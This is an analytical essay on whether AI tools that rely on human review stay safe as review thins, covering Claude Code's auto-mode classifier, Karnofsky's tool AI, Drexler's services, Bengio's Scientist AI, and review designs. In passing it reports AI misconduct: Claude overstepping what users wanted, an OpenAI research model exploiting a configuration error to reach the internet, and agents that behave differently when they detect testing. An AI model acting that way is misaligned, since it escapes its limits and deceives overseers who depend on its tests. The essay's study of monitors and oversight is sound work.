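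| Test | Number of actions | Error rate, quick check only | Error rate, both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions in employees' sessions, wrongly blocked | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real cases of Claude overstepping, wrongly allowed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented attempts to leak data, wrongly allowed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second step made the tool far less annoying but let through roughly three times as many dangerous actions. The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 8% and 30%.

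In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not clearly agreed to let Claude overwrite the project's shared history. An attentive user can judge this better because they know what they meant. Anthropic accepts that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully, and it advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

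Few users seem to be that attentive. In the experiment, paid testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. Anthropic's detailed figures show that the testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed. They would have refused about 16 if their misses had been independent of auto mode's. Using both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%, but it would also have brought back every prompt. Testers with something of their own at stake might have added more.

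The evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and anyone who followed Anthropic's advice would have used manual approval for the riskiest work, where serious harm is more likely however good the review. Another AI model graded the harm, and it might miss some of the same problems as the classifier.

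Anthropic also cites Gusto, a customer where about 10% of sessions included a block, as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". False alarms alone could produce that rate. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, about 10% of sessions with 25 harmless actions will contain at least one block.

Anthropic says business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests, though keen users may have adopted it first. If auto mode caused part of that increase, it moved some human review from approval prompts to pull requests. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps for individuals and teams, where much of the work is not code and may never go through a pull request.

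### The case for automated review

The main argument for automated review is that it can cover outputs no person would have read. An AI reviewer that catches 30% of the faults in such outputs is much better than no reviewer, though it is a poor substitute for a careful colleague.

An AI reviewer also doesn't tire. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same throughout. An AI reviewer can also stop an action before it does harm, whereas a person reading a sample the next morning would be too late. Inside Anthropic, auto mode stopped Claude from shutting down processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster, which would have destroyed running training jobs.

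Finally, an organization can measure an AI reviewer more easily than a person. It can run the reviewer on thousands of outputs with known faults, repeat the test after each update, and publish the miss rate, as Anthropic did. Testing people that often would use up the review time the tests were meant to protect. But the tests cover only the kinds of fault that someone thought to include, so an AI reviewer could pass them all and still miss a new kind of mistake. To find such mistakes, an organization still needs people to read some of what the AI reviewer approved.

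## Whether tools that need full review stay safe when review thins

Many AI tools come with the assumption that a person will check everything they produce. If people don't, the tool may be less safe than its maker claims. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The tool avoids serious harm only if a competent person examines each output.
2. In use, many outputs go unexamined.
3. Nothing else in the system would stop the harm.
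4. Therefore, the tool as people use it lacks the safety claimed for it.

This conclusion is weaker than "the tool is unsafe". A tool that almost never makes a serious mistake may be safe enough even if nobody reads its output, but then its safety comes from its accuracy, not from review. The argument matters most for tools whose makers accept a fairly high error rate because they expect reviewers to catch the errors.

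### Whether every output needs a reader

Full review is unnecessary if an office can tell in advance which outputs could do serious harm. Suppose an office sends 10,000 AI-drafted letters a day, and only the 300 that refuse or reduce a payment could seriously hurt anyone. The office can leave the other 97% unread and lose little protection. If each letter takes 5 minutes to read, this cuts the reading from 833 hours a day to 25.

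This works only if the office sorts the letters by something it knows for certain, such as whether its payment system records a reduction. If the AI system decides which letters are routine, it can make mistakes there too. A routine acknowledgment can also do harm if it gives the wrong deadline for an appeal. With software agents, the office could sort by type of action, since a command that can only read files cannot delete them. But a command to run a setup script looks harmless whatever the script contains.

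Some work can't be sorted into parts that need review and parts that don't. Any citation in an AI-drafted legal brief may be false, and a lawyer has to look them all up to find out which are. The first premise is true of a tool that drafts briefs, at least until software can check the citations.

### Whether outputs go unread in practice

Review coverage doesn't always fall as output grows. It fell sharply at the company that doubled its code output but barely changed in open-source AI projects, except for the accounts that merge code in bulk. Organizations can also keep volume low, or use software that holds every output until someone approves it.

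The evidence about careless review is stronger. In FINRA's figures, 10% of the brokerage messages filed after first use broke its rules, although a qualified supervisor was supposed to have approved every one. Reviewers can be careless even when they have little to read. The local counsel in the *Lexos* case had only a few documents to review and still checked no citations.

A maker that sells a tool to 1,000 offices also has to consider that some will read all of the output and others almost none, and it may not know which are which. It could truthfully claim that the tool is safe with full review, and most of those customers could still learn little from that about their own risk.

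### Whether anything else would stop the harm

Tests can catch faults before an output takes effect, monitoring can catch them soon afterwards, and an office can sometimes reverse the result. These later checks help more if they catch faults that readers miss. Suppose 200 of the office's 10,000 letters are faulty, readers catch 60% of the faults in the letters they read, and later checks catch half of all faults.

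| Later checks | Faulty letters that do harm if people read all 10,000 | If people read 2% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 198 |
| Catch half, regardless of what readers catch | 40 | 99 |
| Catch half, but only faults that readers would also catch | 80 | 100 |

Once people read only 2% of the letters, the later checks account for nearly all the faults caught, and about 100 faulty letters get through whether or not those checks overlap with human reading. The overlap does affect how much the office lost by reading less. Thinning review lets 59 more faulty letters through if the checks are unrelated, and 20 more if the later checks only repeat what readers did.

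Later checks also depend on someone noticing the harm, and a person wrongly refused a benefit may never appeal. Even if an appeal succeeds, the late payment doesn't undo an eviction. The argument therefore holds for a tool that writes benefit refusals if few people appeal, but not for a coding tool whose tests cover everything the code must do.

### Karnofsky's tool AI

The idea that AI would be safer if it only advised people predates today's chatbots. Karnofsky (2012) proposed it in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped run, would not recommend donating to the institute, a group that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. He argued that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. Both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out the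 action, while a tool shows the user the action, its likely effects and the alternatives.

His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the user to follow, change or ignore. He thought even an AI system with general intelligence could work this way and would be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe" than an agent. Such a system would have no goal of its own that it could serve by tricking the user.

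In this proposal, a person checks each recommendation and its predicted effects before acting. Karnofsky doesn't discuss what happens when there are too many recommendations to consider. He does allow less review in one case, where developers could let the system collect data without human approval of particular steps once it is clear that those steps work. That is sensible, but it can take thousands of fault-free results to rule out a rare fault.

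Google Maps is also a poor example of careful review, because many drivers probably follow the suggested route without considering another. They stay safe because they can see the road, and a bad route usually delays them only a few minutes. So Karnofsky's proposal can still work with partial checking if users quickly notice bad results and the losses are small. Neither condition holds for a benefits office that mails letters without reading them.

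Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the group Karnofsky was criticizing, replied that a person often couldn't judge the recommendation. A chess program's reason for choosing a move may be a search through billions of positions. If an AI system recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that it predicts will cure cancer, people may be unable to confirm the prediction themselves. Requiring plans that people can understand isn't enough either, because a system that looks for plans people will accept may find ones that work by changing what people believe.

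This objection concerns the depth of review, since a person could read every recommendation and still catch almost no errors. If Yudkowsky is right, thinning review does little extra damage on such tasks, because full review offered little protection to begin with. The objection applies much less to benefit letters and court filings, where a competent person with enough time can find most faults.

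Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's claim that software usually works as a tool. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their stability controls without human input, because getting it would take too much effort or add too little. Gwern later made a similar economic argument for agents.

### Drexler's bounded services

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* gives people a role that depends less on reading individual outputs. He distinguishes participating in the AI research process, which can slow it down, from guiding it by setting objectives and judging results, and from monitoring it for problems that call for intervention. He argues that researchers could speed up basic AI research by participating less while still guiding and monitoring it.

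Drexler limits this argument to basic research because its results don't have to affect the outside world directly. That separation from the outside world can fail, as when an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. He expects many practical applications to need extensive human involvement, and code changes, letters and claim decisions are all practical applications.

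For applications, Drexler proposes systems with narrow tasks and limited resources, which restricts the harm an unread output can do. He would also train AI models to predict what people would approve of or worry about, and use those predictions to direct "scarce human attention". A system would ask a person when it expected concern but was unsure of approval. This method also chooses outputs by risk, and it has the same weakness. Drexler notes that such models may judge a plan's intended effects well but miss the unintended ones. They might therefore miss an invented citation.

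He expects people to hand over decisions that need a fast response, such as steering a missile, but to keep strategic ones. He argues that an AI system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so people gain little by giving up the choice. Even under time pressure, a leader could scan the options and "make a quick, gut choice". But a leader who does this picks an option without reviewing them, and will choose badly if all of them are flawed.

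The quality of unread advice therefore matters a great deal. Drexler warns that a system built to produce results through its advice will tend to manipulate people into accepting that advice. He proposes that developers instead optimize for the expected result *assuming the person accepts the advice*. That result doesn't depend on how likely the person is to accept, so the system gains nothing by persuading them. He admits that competition may still favor appealing but harmful advice. People who skim are probably the easiest to mislead with it.

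Drexler would also use AI systems to monitor other AI systems, and argues that developers can easily prevent them from colluding. But AI reviewers can miss the same faults without colluding, because they were trained on similar data. His proposal stays safer than Karnofsky's when people check only some outputs, because narrow tasks limit the damage from any one output. It offers less protection against thousands of small harms that no monitor recognizes.

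### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains data and estimates probabilities instead of pursuing goals. The paper suggests using it to help scientists, check the actions of AI agents, and help develop more advanced AI safely.

When it checks an agent, it works in three steps:

1. It considers the plausible interpretations of a safety rule.
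2. It estimates the probability that the proposed action violates at least one of them.
3. If the probability is above a set threshold, the system blocks the action.

People write the rule and choose the threshold, but no one has to read each action. Because the review is automated, a shortage of human readers doesn't weaken it, and its safety depends on the accuracy of the estimates. In the short term, the researchers plan to adapt existing language models for the job, which they describe as "not perfectly reliable".

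A Scientist AI that answers questions depends more on its users to stay safe. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that its answers can affect the world through the people who act on them. They would give it no memory between questions, and explain that feeding its answers and new observations back into it could turn it into an agent. A user who carries out every suggestion without reviewing it and pastes the results into the next question creates this feedback loop by hand.

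A later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), gives a mathematical argument that such a system is unlikely to develop harmful aims of its own. Its training data would separate established facts from claims that someone made, and training would never reward it for the effects of its answers. Before releasing an answer, the software around it would compare the odds of a specified harm with and without the answer, and withhold the answer if it raised the odds too much. For example, if the limit were a doubling of the odds and the risk without the answer were 1%, the software would withhold any answer that raised the risk to about 2% or more.

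Their main result is a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

They group possible predictors by how well they meet the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any such group before training, and *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. They argue that *R* is small because a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions to cause the kind of disaster they have in mind, and that *C* is small because nothing in training rewards this. These are plausibility arguments, and the researchers have not measured either number in a working system.

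People would decide what counts as harm and audit the surrounding software's rules. Neither job grows with the number of outputs, so in principle the design stays safe when review thins. But the guarantee doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse by people, or agents built on top of the predictor. A wrongly refused benefit is usually an honest mistake. The guarantee also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which is false if someone needs the letter to get paid.

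Risk also accumulates as the number of outputs grows. If each of 70 outputs raises the odds of some harm by 1%, each is far below the limit of doubling the odds, but together they double them. Bengio and colleagues set a separate limit on the risk from the whole deployment. However, their argument that a perfectly trained predictor would be safe assumes that it would stay within this limit, which becomes harder to guarantee with more outputs.

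Other controls could cover some of what the guarantee leaves out. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to install a software patch. The Scientist AI would predict the patch's benefits and harms, and other software would compare them with set thresholds before allowing it. The paper recommends adding independent verification and other controls whose failures are at least partly unrelated to the Scientist AI's, which could catch some of its honest mistakes.

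Scientist AI is still in development. In September 2026, LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to build it, received C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments for researchers and computing power, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. The 2026 paper lists what the software that labels the training data must do, but gives no finished method. So there is no catch rate yet to compare with a tired human reader's.

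| Proposal | What people check | What happens if they check only some outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's tool AI | Each recommendation and its predicted effects | Safe if users notice bad results quickly and losses are small |
| Drexler's services | Objectives, results, warnings and strategic choices | Safer if tasks are narrow, but monitors may miss unintended effects |
| Scientist AI that answers questions | Each answer before acting on it | Safety depends on how accurate the answers are |
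| Scientist AI that checks agents | The safety rule, the threshold and the surrounding software | Little changes, because safety never depended on people reading each output |

### Who is responsible for an unread output

An office can stop reading its AI output without anyone making a reckless choice, if the volume grows while the staff stays the same and people approve things faster. Karnofsky and Drexler consider a different case, in which someone ignores caution. Karnofsky writes that a programmer who released a powerful agent to gain an advantage would be "deliberately ignoring conventional wisdom". Drexler suggests that if safety need not slow development much, unsafe development is mainly a problem of bad actors.

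Suppose two claims officers each approve all their letters without reading them, and each lets through a letter that wrongly refuses a benefit. The first has 60 letters a day to check, which would take 5 hours at 5 minutes each. The second has 600, which would take 50 hours. The first officer could have found the mistake and is responsible for missing it, but it would be unfair to blame the second, who couldn't have read everything, for missing this particular letter.

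The second officer was still wrong to approve letters as though someone had reviewed them. The officer could have reported the problem, read as many of the riskiest letters as time allowed, or refused to approve the rest. How much blame the officer deserves depends on how bad the consequences of refusing would have been. Whoever assigned one person 50 hours of reading a day is more responsible for the wrong decision, especially if they knew the officer was approving everything.

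The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it, and this protects the system and the organization behind it. The second officer fits the description, but the first doesn't, because reading 60 letters a day was possible.

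Calling Cigna's doctors a crumple zone captures the company's role but understates their own responsibility. At five minutes per file, the doctor who rejected about 60,000 claims in a month would have needed 5,000 hours, and no month has more than 744. Yet the doctors knew they had not opened the files, and patients bore the consequences of the mistakes.

A developer who starts ten coding agents at once can't excuse a bad change by saying that nobody could read so much code, because the developer chose the volume. At the company He and colleagues studied, however, the chief technology officer set the target of doubling output, so management bears much of the responsibility for the extra reading.

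A simple way to judge such cases is to compare the hours of reading an assignment required with the hours the person had. Only hours in which the person can still find faults should count, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. An officer whose reading just fits into an eight-hour day may therefore have an impossible job.

### What the maker owes

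A maker that could foresee thin review shares the responsibility. Any maker can probably foresee it now, given how often people approve permission prompts and sign claims unread. Anthropic measured the problem in its own product, published the results and then changed the default. A maker with similar data would be misleading its customers if it kept describing users' approval as its main safeguard.

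At a minimum, the maker should say how much review its safety claim depends on. If a letter-writing tool needs five minutes of reading per letter, an office that plans to send 10,000 letters a day can work out that it needs about 139 people reading for six hours each. Most offices would see that they weren't going to do this. The maker should also test the tool with reviewers who have a normal workload and have used it for weeks, and publish how many serious faults get through when people read only some of the output.

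If a maker can see how customers use its tool, its duty shouldn't end with the sale. Software can record that someone approved 200 letters in two minutes. A maker that receives such records and does nothing can hardly claim later that it expected careful reading. It could warn the customer, slow the tool down, or change the design so that safety depends less on the reviewer.

Makers can reasonably object that they don't control their customers. If an office promises to read everything and then lays off its reviewers, or turns off a safeguard that the maker provided, more of the responsibility moves to the office. But a warning to check every output isn't enough if the maker knows that almost nobody will follow it, particularly if the maker advertises the time customers will save.

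The office and the maker can both be responsible when a letter goes out unread. The office chose the volume of letters, and the maker sold a tool that relied on full review for its safety, though it had reason to doubt that people would keep reviewing everything. Blaming only the person who clicked "approve" would give both less reason to change.

### A thinly reviewed tool or an agent

A tool that is less safe than its maker claims may still be the best choice. Suppose the office could replace its letter-writing tool with an agent that nobody reviews, but whose developers trained it to check its work and to stop when unsure. The comparison uses invented rates and assumes that each arrangement handles 10,000 letters.

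| Arrangement | Faulty before review | Caught by people | Faulty letters sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool, people read everything | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| Tool, people read 2% | 200 | 2 | 198 |
| Careful agent, no human review | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The careful agent does better than the tool even when people read everything the tool writes, but the table counts all faults as equally bad. If the agent's average fault does more than about four times as much harm as the tool's, the thinly reviewed tool is safer. The fully reviewed tool is safer if the agent's average fault does more than 1.6 times as much harm.

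An agent's mistakes could easily do much more harm than a drafting tool's. An agent that can send letters, change records and move money may misunderstand one instruction and act on the mistake fifty times before anyone notices. A drafting tool that makes the same mistake produces one bad letter at a time, and the office still controls the mailing, so it can hold the next batch and have people read it. An office that has given an agent control of the whole process may find it harder to bring back human review.

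A tool whose output nobody reads is already acting without supervision, and its maker may have left out protections because a person was supposed to catch the errors. A developer who knows that nobody will review an agent's work has a stronger reason to teach it to test its results and ask for help. Thin review can also create false confidence. People may be less likely to question a letter that an officer approved than one they know software sent.

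The best direct evidence comes from Claude Code, where auto mode stopped far more dangerous commands than paid testers did. But a separate AI model did the blocking, so the result doesn't show that an agent trained to be careful can work safely without a reviewer. The incident in which OpenAI's research model reached the internet is a reason to doubt that one can.

Bengio and colleagues give a more general reason in their 2025 paper, arguing that an agent can learn a goal that leads to good behavior in training and testing but bad behavior later. Their 2026 paper cites evidence that AI systems can tell when they are being tested and change their behavior. An agent with a low fault rate in a test may therefore have a higher one in use. The same could be true of a tool, but an agent can do more to pursue a goal that its developers didn't intend.

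An experiment could settle part of the question. An organization could randomly assign similar tasks to a tool whose reviewers have a normal workload, the same tool with unhurried full review, or an agent with its own safeguards. It would plant some known faults and run the trial for months, long enough for reviewers to fall into habits. It would compare the total harm in each group, not just the number of mistakes. The agent's tasks should include some where cutting corners would help it finish, since its care is most likely to fail on those.

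Rare disasters would be the hardest to measure. By the rule of three, ruling out an accident rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tasks without an accident, under conditions close to real use. An office that sends routine letters could run such a trial in a few days or weeks, although finding out which letters had done harm would take longer. A company deciding whether an agent should control its servers would have far fewer tasks to learn from, and much more to lose if the agent failed during the trial.

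## Tool designs that do not need every output read

Developers can build a reasonably safe tool even if they don't expect people to read everything it produces. They can limit how much it produces, make the output easier to check, restrict the harm an unread output can do, reserve full review for the riskiest outputs, or train the system to avoid harm without supervision.

### Limiting production to review capacity

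Throttling means producing no more than people can read. Open-source projects, which usually let anyone propose code, have gone furthest with this. In *Stay away from my trash!*, Ruiz (2026) explains the decision to automatically close all pull requests from outsiders to his drawing tool, tldraw. Many AI-written submissions looked good and passed their tests, but some tried to fix bugs that didn't exist. Ruiz traced those to his own AI command, which turned his rough notes into professional-looking bug reports, some of them wrong. Outsiders' AI tools then wrote code based on those reports.

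Other projects restrict outsiders less. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, analyzed the rules on AI contributions in 67 prominent projects. One of them, Jaeger, limits how many pull requests a new contributor can have open at once. Yang and colleagues did not test whether such rules work. The game engine Godot (2026) plans to ban substantial AI-written code and to bar people with three or fewer merged pull requests from proposing new features without permission.

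The main drawback is losing newcomers, some of whom would have become reviewers. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studied 294 widely used projects and found that pull requests increased in 2025 while the share that projects merged fell. Among one-time contributors, the merge rate was 18% lower than predicted from earlier years. Worse submissions, warier maintainers or both could explain this. The paper warns that closing a project to outsiders protects its reviewers now but leaves fewer people to replace them. Godot hopes to avoid this by starting newcomers on bug fixes and documentation.

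Throttles also tend to apply only to outsiders. OpenAI's Codex project accepts no outside code, because reviewing it can take longer than writing a fix, according to OpenAI's *Contributing*. But OpenAI also reports that its own weekly volume of pull requests has more than doubled since the fourth quarter. The software company Vercel claims that agents wrote 25–35% of the pull requests it merged in one project four weeks after it set them up, according to Latent Space. Vercel has reason to trust its own agents more than a stranger's, because it knows their record, but its staff still have to review their work. To match output to review capacity, a throttle would have to cover a project's own agents too.

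Companies can limit how many pull requests each agent can have open, as Jaeger does for newcomers, or limit the size of each pull request. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 18% of developers had used or seen rules that block oversized pull requests.

### Making outputs cheaper to check

A tool can also supply evidence that takes less effort to check than the output itself. The strictest kind is a formal proof. Someone writes a precise specification of what a program must do, and a small checking program confirms that every step of the proof that the program meets it follows logically. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture closely linked to prime numbers. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that software can check, and was far too long for anyone to read. The nonprofit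 that develops Lean ran its checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

Ordinary software can have proofs too. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes an automated system that wrote specifications and proofs for three existing codebases with almost no human labor. The system produced more than 1,200 checked theorems and found bugs in a drone autopilot. Amazon's cloud business uses Lean to verify Cedar, its language for access rules, according to *Asking the Right Question* (2026).

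Tests take less effort than proofs but are weaker evidence, because they cover only the cases that someone runs, while a proof covers every case that meets its assumptions. Yang and colleagues report that the Kornia project requires contributors to paste in their test logs, and that llama.cpp requires security reports to include a working demonstration of the problem. The demonstration is better evidence than a pasted log because maintainers can run it themselves. AI can fabricate evidence that people only look at. Afroz and colleagues quote a mentor who had received AI-generated screenshots of an interface that did not exist.

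Citations can work the same way. Software that looked up every case in a legal brief would have caught the invented one in *Lexos*. A lawyer would still have to judge whether the real cases support the argument, but a link to the relevant passage would make that quicker.

### Who checks the specification

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification. In one project, AI converted the compression library zlib to Lean in about a week and produced 32,000 lines of proof. In plain language, the requirement was that decompressing compressed data should return the original. According to AI Engineer (2026), a conference's account of the project, the theorem covers only inputs smaller than 1 GiB. This limit may be reasonable, but someone who knew only that the proof had passed would not know about it.

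Software can also verify something different from what people read. In September 2026, OpenAI released a Lean proof with a paper that claimed to solve the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge later showed that the Lean proof does not match the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean proof probably does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs.

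The Riemann hypothesis is an unusually easy case because its statement is short and mathematicians agree on it. The Lean community confirmed that the statement in the proof matched the standard one, according to News Maven's *17 million lines of code to solve a 167-year-old enigma* (2026). Nobody has a short, agreed statement of when it is fair to refuse a benefit. Software can check that a refusal letter quotes the right income limit, but a person has to judge whether the office understood the applicant's circumstances.

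AI systems can help check specifications. In *claimcheck* (Amster and Baker, 2026), one model translates a specification back into English without seeing the original request, and another judges whether the translation and the request express the same guarantee. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) describes a method in which a model writes the specification separately in two formal languages, and software accepts it only if it can prove the two versions equivalent. Both methods should catch slips in translation, but a model that misunderstands the request could make the same mistake twice. The person who made the request should therefore read the specification, or at least its English translation. This is practical if the specification is much shorter than the code, as in the zlib project.

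People can also learn little from a correct proof. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed OpenAI's 166-page paper was correct but had learned little from it. Engineers who have to change a verified program that nobody understands may face a similar problem. Most software has no proof. Ammann (2026), who leads a program on this problem at the UK research agency ARIA, writes that people's ability to verify software has not kept pace with how fast AI writes it.

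### Limiting what an unread output can do

The harm from an unread output depends on what the tool is allowed to do and how quickly people can undo what it does. Copilot works on its own copy of the code, so a bad change that nobody reads does little harm as long as it stays there.

Staged release limits harm after an output takes effect. If a company with a million users first sends an update to 1% of them, a fault that affects everyone who receives it reaches 10,000 people instead of a million. But if a fault affects only one user in 100,000, there is only about a 10% chance that anyone in the first group will encounter it. Like sampling, staged release therefore works well against common faults but poorly against rare ones.

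Reversal depends on someone noticing the fault, and restoring the old version of a program doesn't repair everything the faulty version did. Some harms are impossible to reverse:

- A company can replace a leaked password but cannot recall private data that others have copied.
- Nobody can restore a deleted file that had no backup.
- An office can correct a wrongful refusal and pay what it owes, but it can't undo an eviction that happened in the meantime.
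- Money sent to a fraudster may be gone within hours.

For these, the tool must wait before acting or be unable to act at all. An office could hold refusal letters overnight, or let the tool send no more than 50 a day, so that a misunderstood rule harms at most 50 people before the next morning's check.

These limits slow work down and make the tool less useful, so people remove them, as many Claude Code users did by writing broad rules that let shell commands run without asking. Limits can also fail by accident, as when OpenAI's research model reached the internet through a configuration error. Others have gaps, like the Claude Code setting that lets the assistant delete files in the project folder.

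### Sorting outputs by stakes

Sorting outputs by stakes can save reviewers most of the reading, as in the office that reads only the letters refusing or reducing a payment. The difficulty is deciding which outputs are high-stakes.

Authors can sort their own changes by risk. *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works* (2026) recommends that each pull request state its risk level, which parts AI wrote, what proof there is that it works, and where the author wants a reviewer to look. But an author in a hurry has a reason to choose a low risk level, and an author who hasn't read the code may not know the right one.

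Reviewers can also decide for themselves which changes need the most attention. Of the developers who answered a question from Newman and colleagues about managing their attention, 36% said they assessed a change's risk to decide how much attention to give it, and 40% said they sorted their queue by importance or by where they could add the most value. Reviewers know the code, but if they don't record their choices, nobody else can tell which changes got only a quick look.

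AI systems can also sort output for review, but the existing ones may sort by the wrong thing. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) describes a model, trained on 33,707 pull requests by agents, that uses simple features such as file types and the size of the change to predict which ones will take the most effort to review. People who review the 20% it ranks highest see 69% of the high-effort pull requests, about 3.5 times as many as they would by choosing at random. But a change that takes little effort to review can still have high stakes. A one-line change to a payment rule could cost a company millions, and the paper suggests fast-tracking simple fixes.

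A fixed rule is harder to manipulate. *AI writes code faster* recommends that a person review any change that touches logins, payments, secrets or untrusted input. A project can apply most of this rule automatically by requiring approval for changes to particular files. The rule will still miss some serious faults. For example, the AI-written change that affected how users view their mail might have touched none of those files. An organization that sorts its outputs therefore also needs to read a random sample of those labeled low-stakes to find out what the rule misses.

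### Building care into the system

Developers can also train a system to consider the consequences of its actions, check its own work, and stop or ask when unsure. Human review then becomes a second safeguard. With Ruiz's command, by contrast, the AI sometimes responded to a note that was too vague by inventing a bug instead of asking what he meant.

The simplest way to make AI agents more careful is to instruct them to be. The JabRef project uses an instruction file to tell agents never to commit generated code without human review and not to write entire pull requests. Yang and colleagues point out that this works only if the agents read the file and comply. Training has a deeper effect because it shapes what a system does when it has no rule to follow. Even so, Anthropic's auto mode relies on a separate model, rather than Claude's own judgment, to block actions that go beyond what the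 user wanted.

A system that stops to ask whenever it is unsure produces more prompts, which people may learn to approve by habit. A single model update can also make a system careless in every office that uses it.

No one can yet verify that a system is reliably careful. Testing can reveal carelessness, but a clean result can't rule out rare failures, and a system that recognizes a test may behave differently in use. Nor can anyone yet inspect a trained model and confirm what it will do in a new situation. Even Scientist AI's guarantee depends on quantities that nobody has measured. Built-in care is still worth having, but a maker can't yet treat it as proof that human review is unnecessary.

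### A safety claim with a stated review condition

A maker whose tool still depends on human review could say so in a form that customers can check. The claim would have four parts:

1. **The condition:** the coverage and catch rate that the claim assumes.
2. **The result:** what share of serious faults should be stopped if the condition holds.
3. **The measurement:** how the maker or customer checks coverage and catch rate in use.
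4. **The response:** what the tool stops doing if either falls below the limit.

Suppose a maker claims that human review of its code assistant's changes stops at least half of all serious faults, and that reviewers catch 60% of the serious faults in what they read. If faulty changes are as likely to be reviewed as sound ones, reviewers have to read at least about 83% of all changes, because 0.83 × 0.6 is about 0.5.

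If this assistant had written the code at the company that He and colleagues studied, where coverage fell from 89% to 68%, reviewers would have stopped 53% of serious faults at the higher coverage and 41% at the lower. The claim would have held at 89%. The table shows what would have happened to this and other claims.

| Claim | At 68% human coverage |
|---|---|
| A person reviews every change | False, and already false at 89% |
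| Human review stops at least half of serious faults | False, unless reviewers catch at least 74% of the faults in what they read |
| A person or an AI reviewer looks at every change | Unknown, because up to 16% of changes may have had neither |
| A person reviews every change to payment and login code | Possibly true, but the company would have to measure coverage of that code separately |
| Every merged change passes the project's tests | Still true if the project enforces it, though tests miss some faults |
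| The assistant cannot read the company's passwords | Still true if nobody has widened its permissions |

The claims that still hold don't depend on how much people read. The claim about payment and login code could still hold because the company's reviewers had time to cover 68% of changes, which is probably more than enough for the sensitive ones.

Coverage is easy to measure because the code-hosting service records who reviewed each change. But reviewers can raise it by clicking "approve" more often, so a minimum for coverage alone would encourage approvals without comments. At this company, only about 21% of changes had a written comment from a human reviewer. If those were the only changes that people read carefully, review would have stopped about 13% of serious faults instead of 41%.

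The company could measure the catch rate by planting known faults in changes, then removing any that reviewers miss before those changes take effect. With about 90 planted faults, it could estimate a 60% catch rate to within 10 percentage points. At 20 minutes per review, this would take reviewers about 30 hours. The planted faults would have to resemble the assistant's real ones, and reviewers shouldn't know which changes contain them.

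The measurements should also cover each team separately. The company's 68% could have come from one group of teams that made 70% of the changes and reviewed 90% of them, and another that made the other 30% and reviewed only 17%. A limit on the average would let the second group continue until the first group's review rate fell too.

When coverage falls below 83%, the assistant could stop opening new pull requests until reviewers catch up, or work only on code where faults do little harm. With the same number of human reviews, the company could have kept coverage at 83% by producing about 18% fewer pull requests, and its total would still have grown about 2.5-fold instead of 3.1-fold. This assumes that reviewers would have worked as carefully as the claim requires, which nobody measured.

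Claude Code already has a limit of this type, since auto mode goes back to asking the user after repeated blocks. But that limit responds to the assistant's behavior, not the reviewer's. A limit based on the reviewer's behavior would require customers to share their review records with the maker, or at least let the software read them. Some would refuse, and the maker could then offer them only claims that don't depend on review.

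### Which designs would last under competition

Competition puts the most pressure on safeguards that slow a firm down every day. A throttle on a company's own tools slows the company most directly, and a manager can remove it by changing a setting. Throttles on outsiders are likely to last longer, because they save maintainers time and mostly burden the people they turn away. GitHub's controls on who can open pull requests are optional, as GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* explains, but a maintainer with too much to read has little reason to turn them off.

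Checkable outputs have better prospects because they can speed up a firm's work. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that once AI can write verified software as easily as unverified software, "verification is no longer a cost." He has an interest in this being true, and it isn't yet true of most software. But a firm that can replace months of testing with a proof has a commercial reason to do so. The pressure to save time would then shift to the specification, because a hurried firm could specify and prove something easier than what its customers need.

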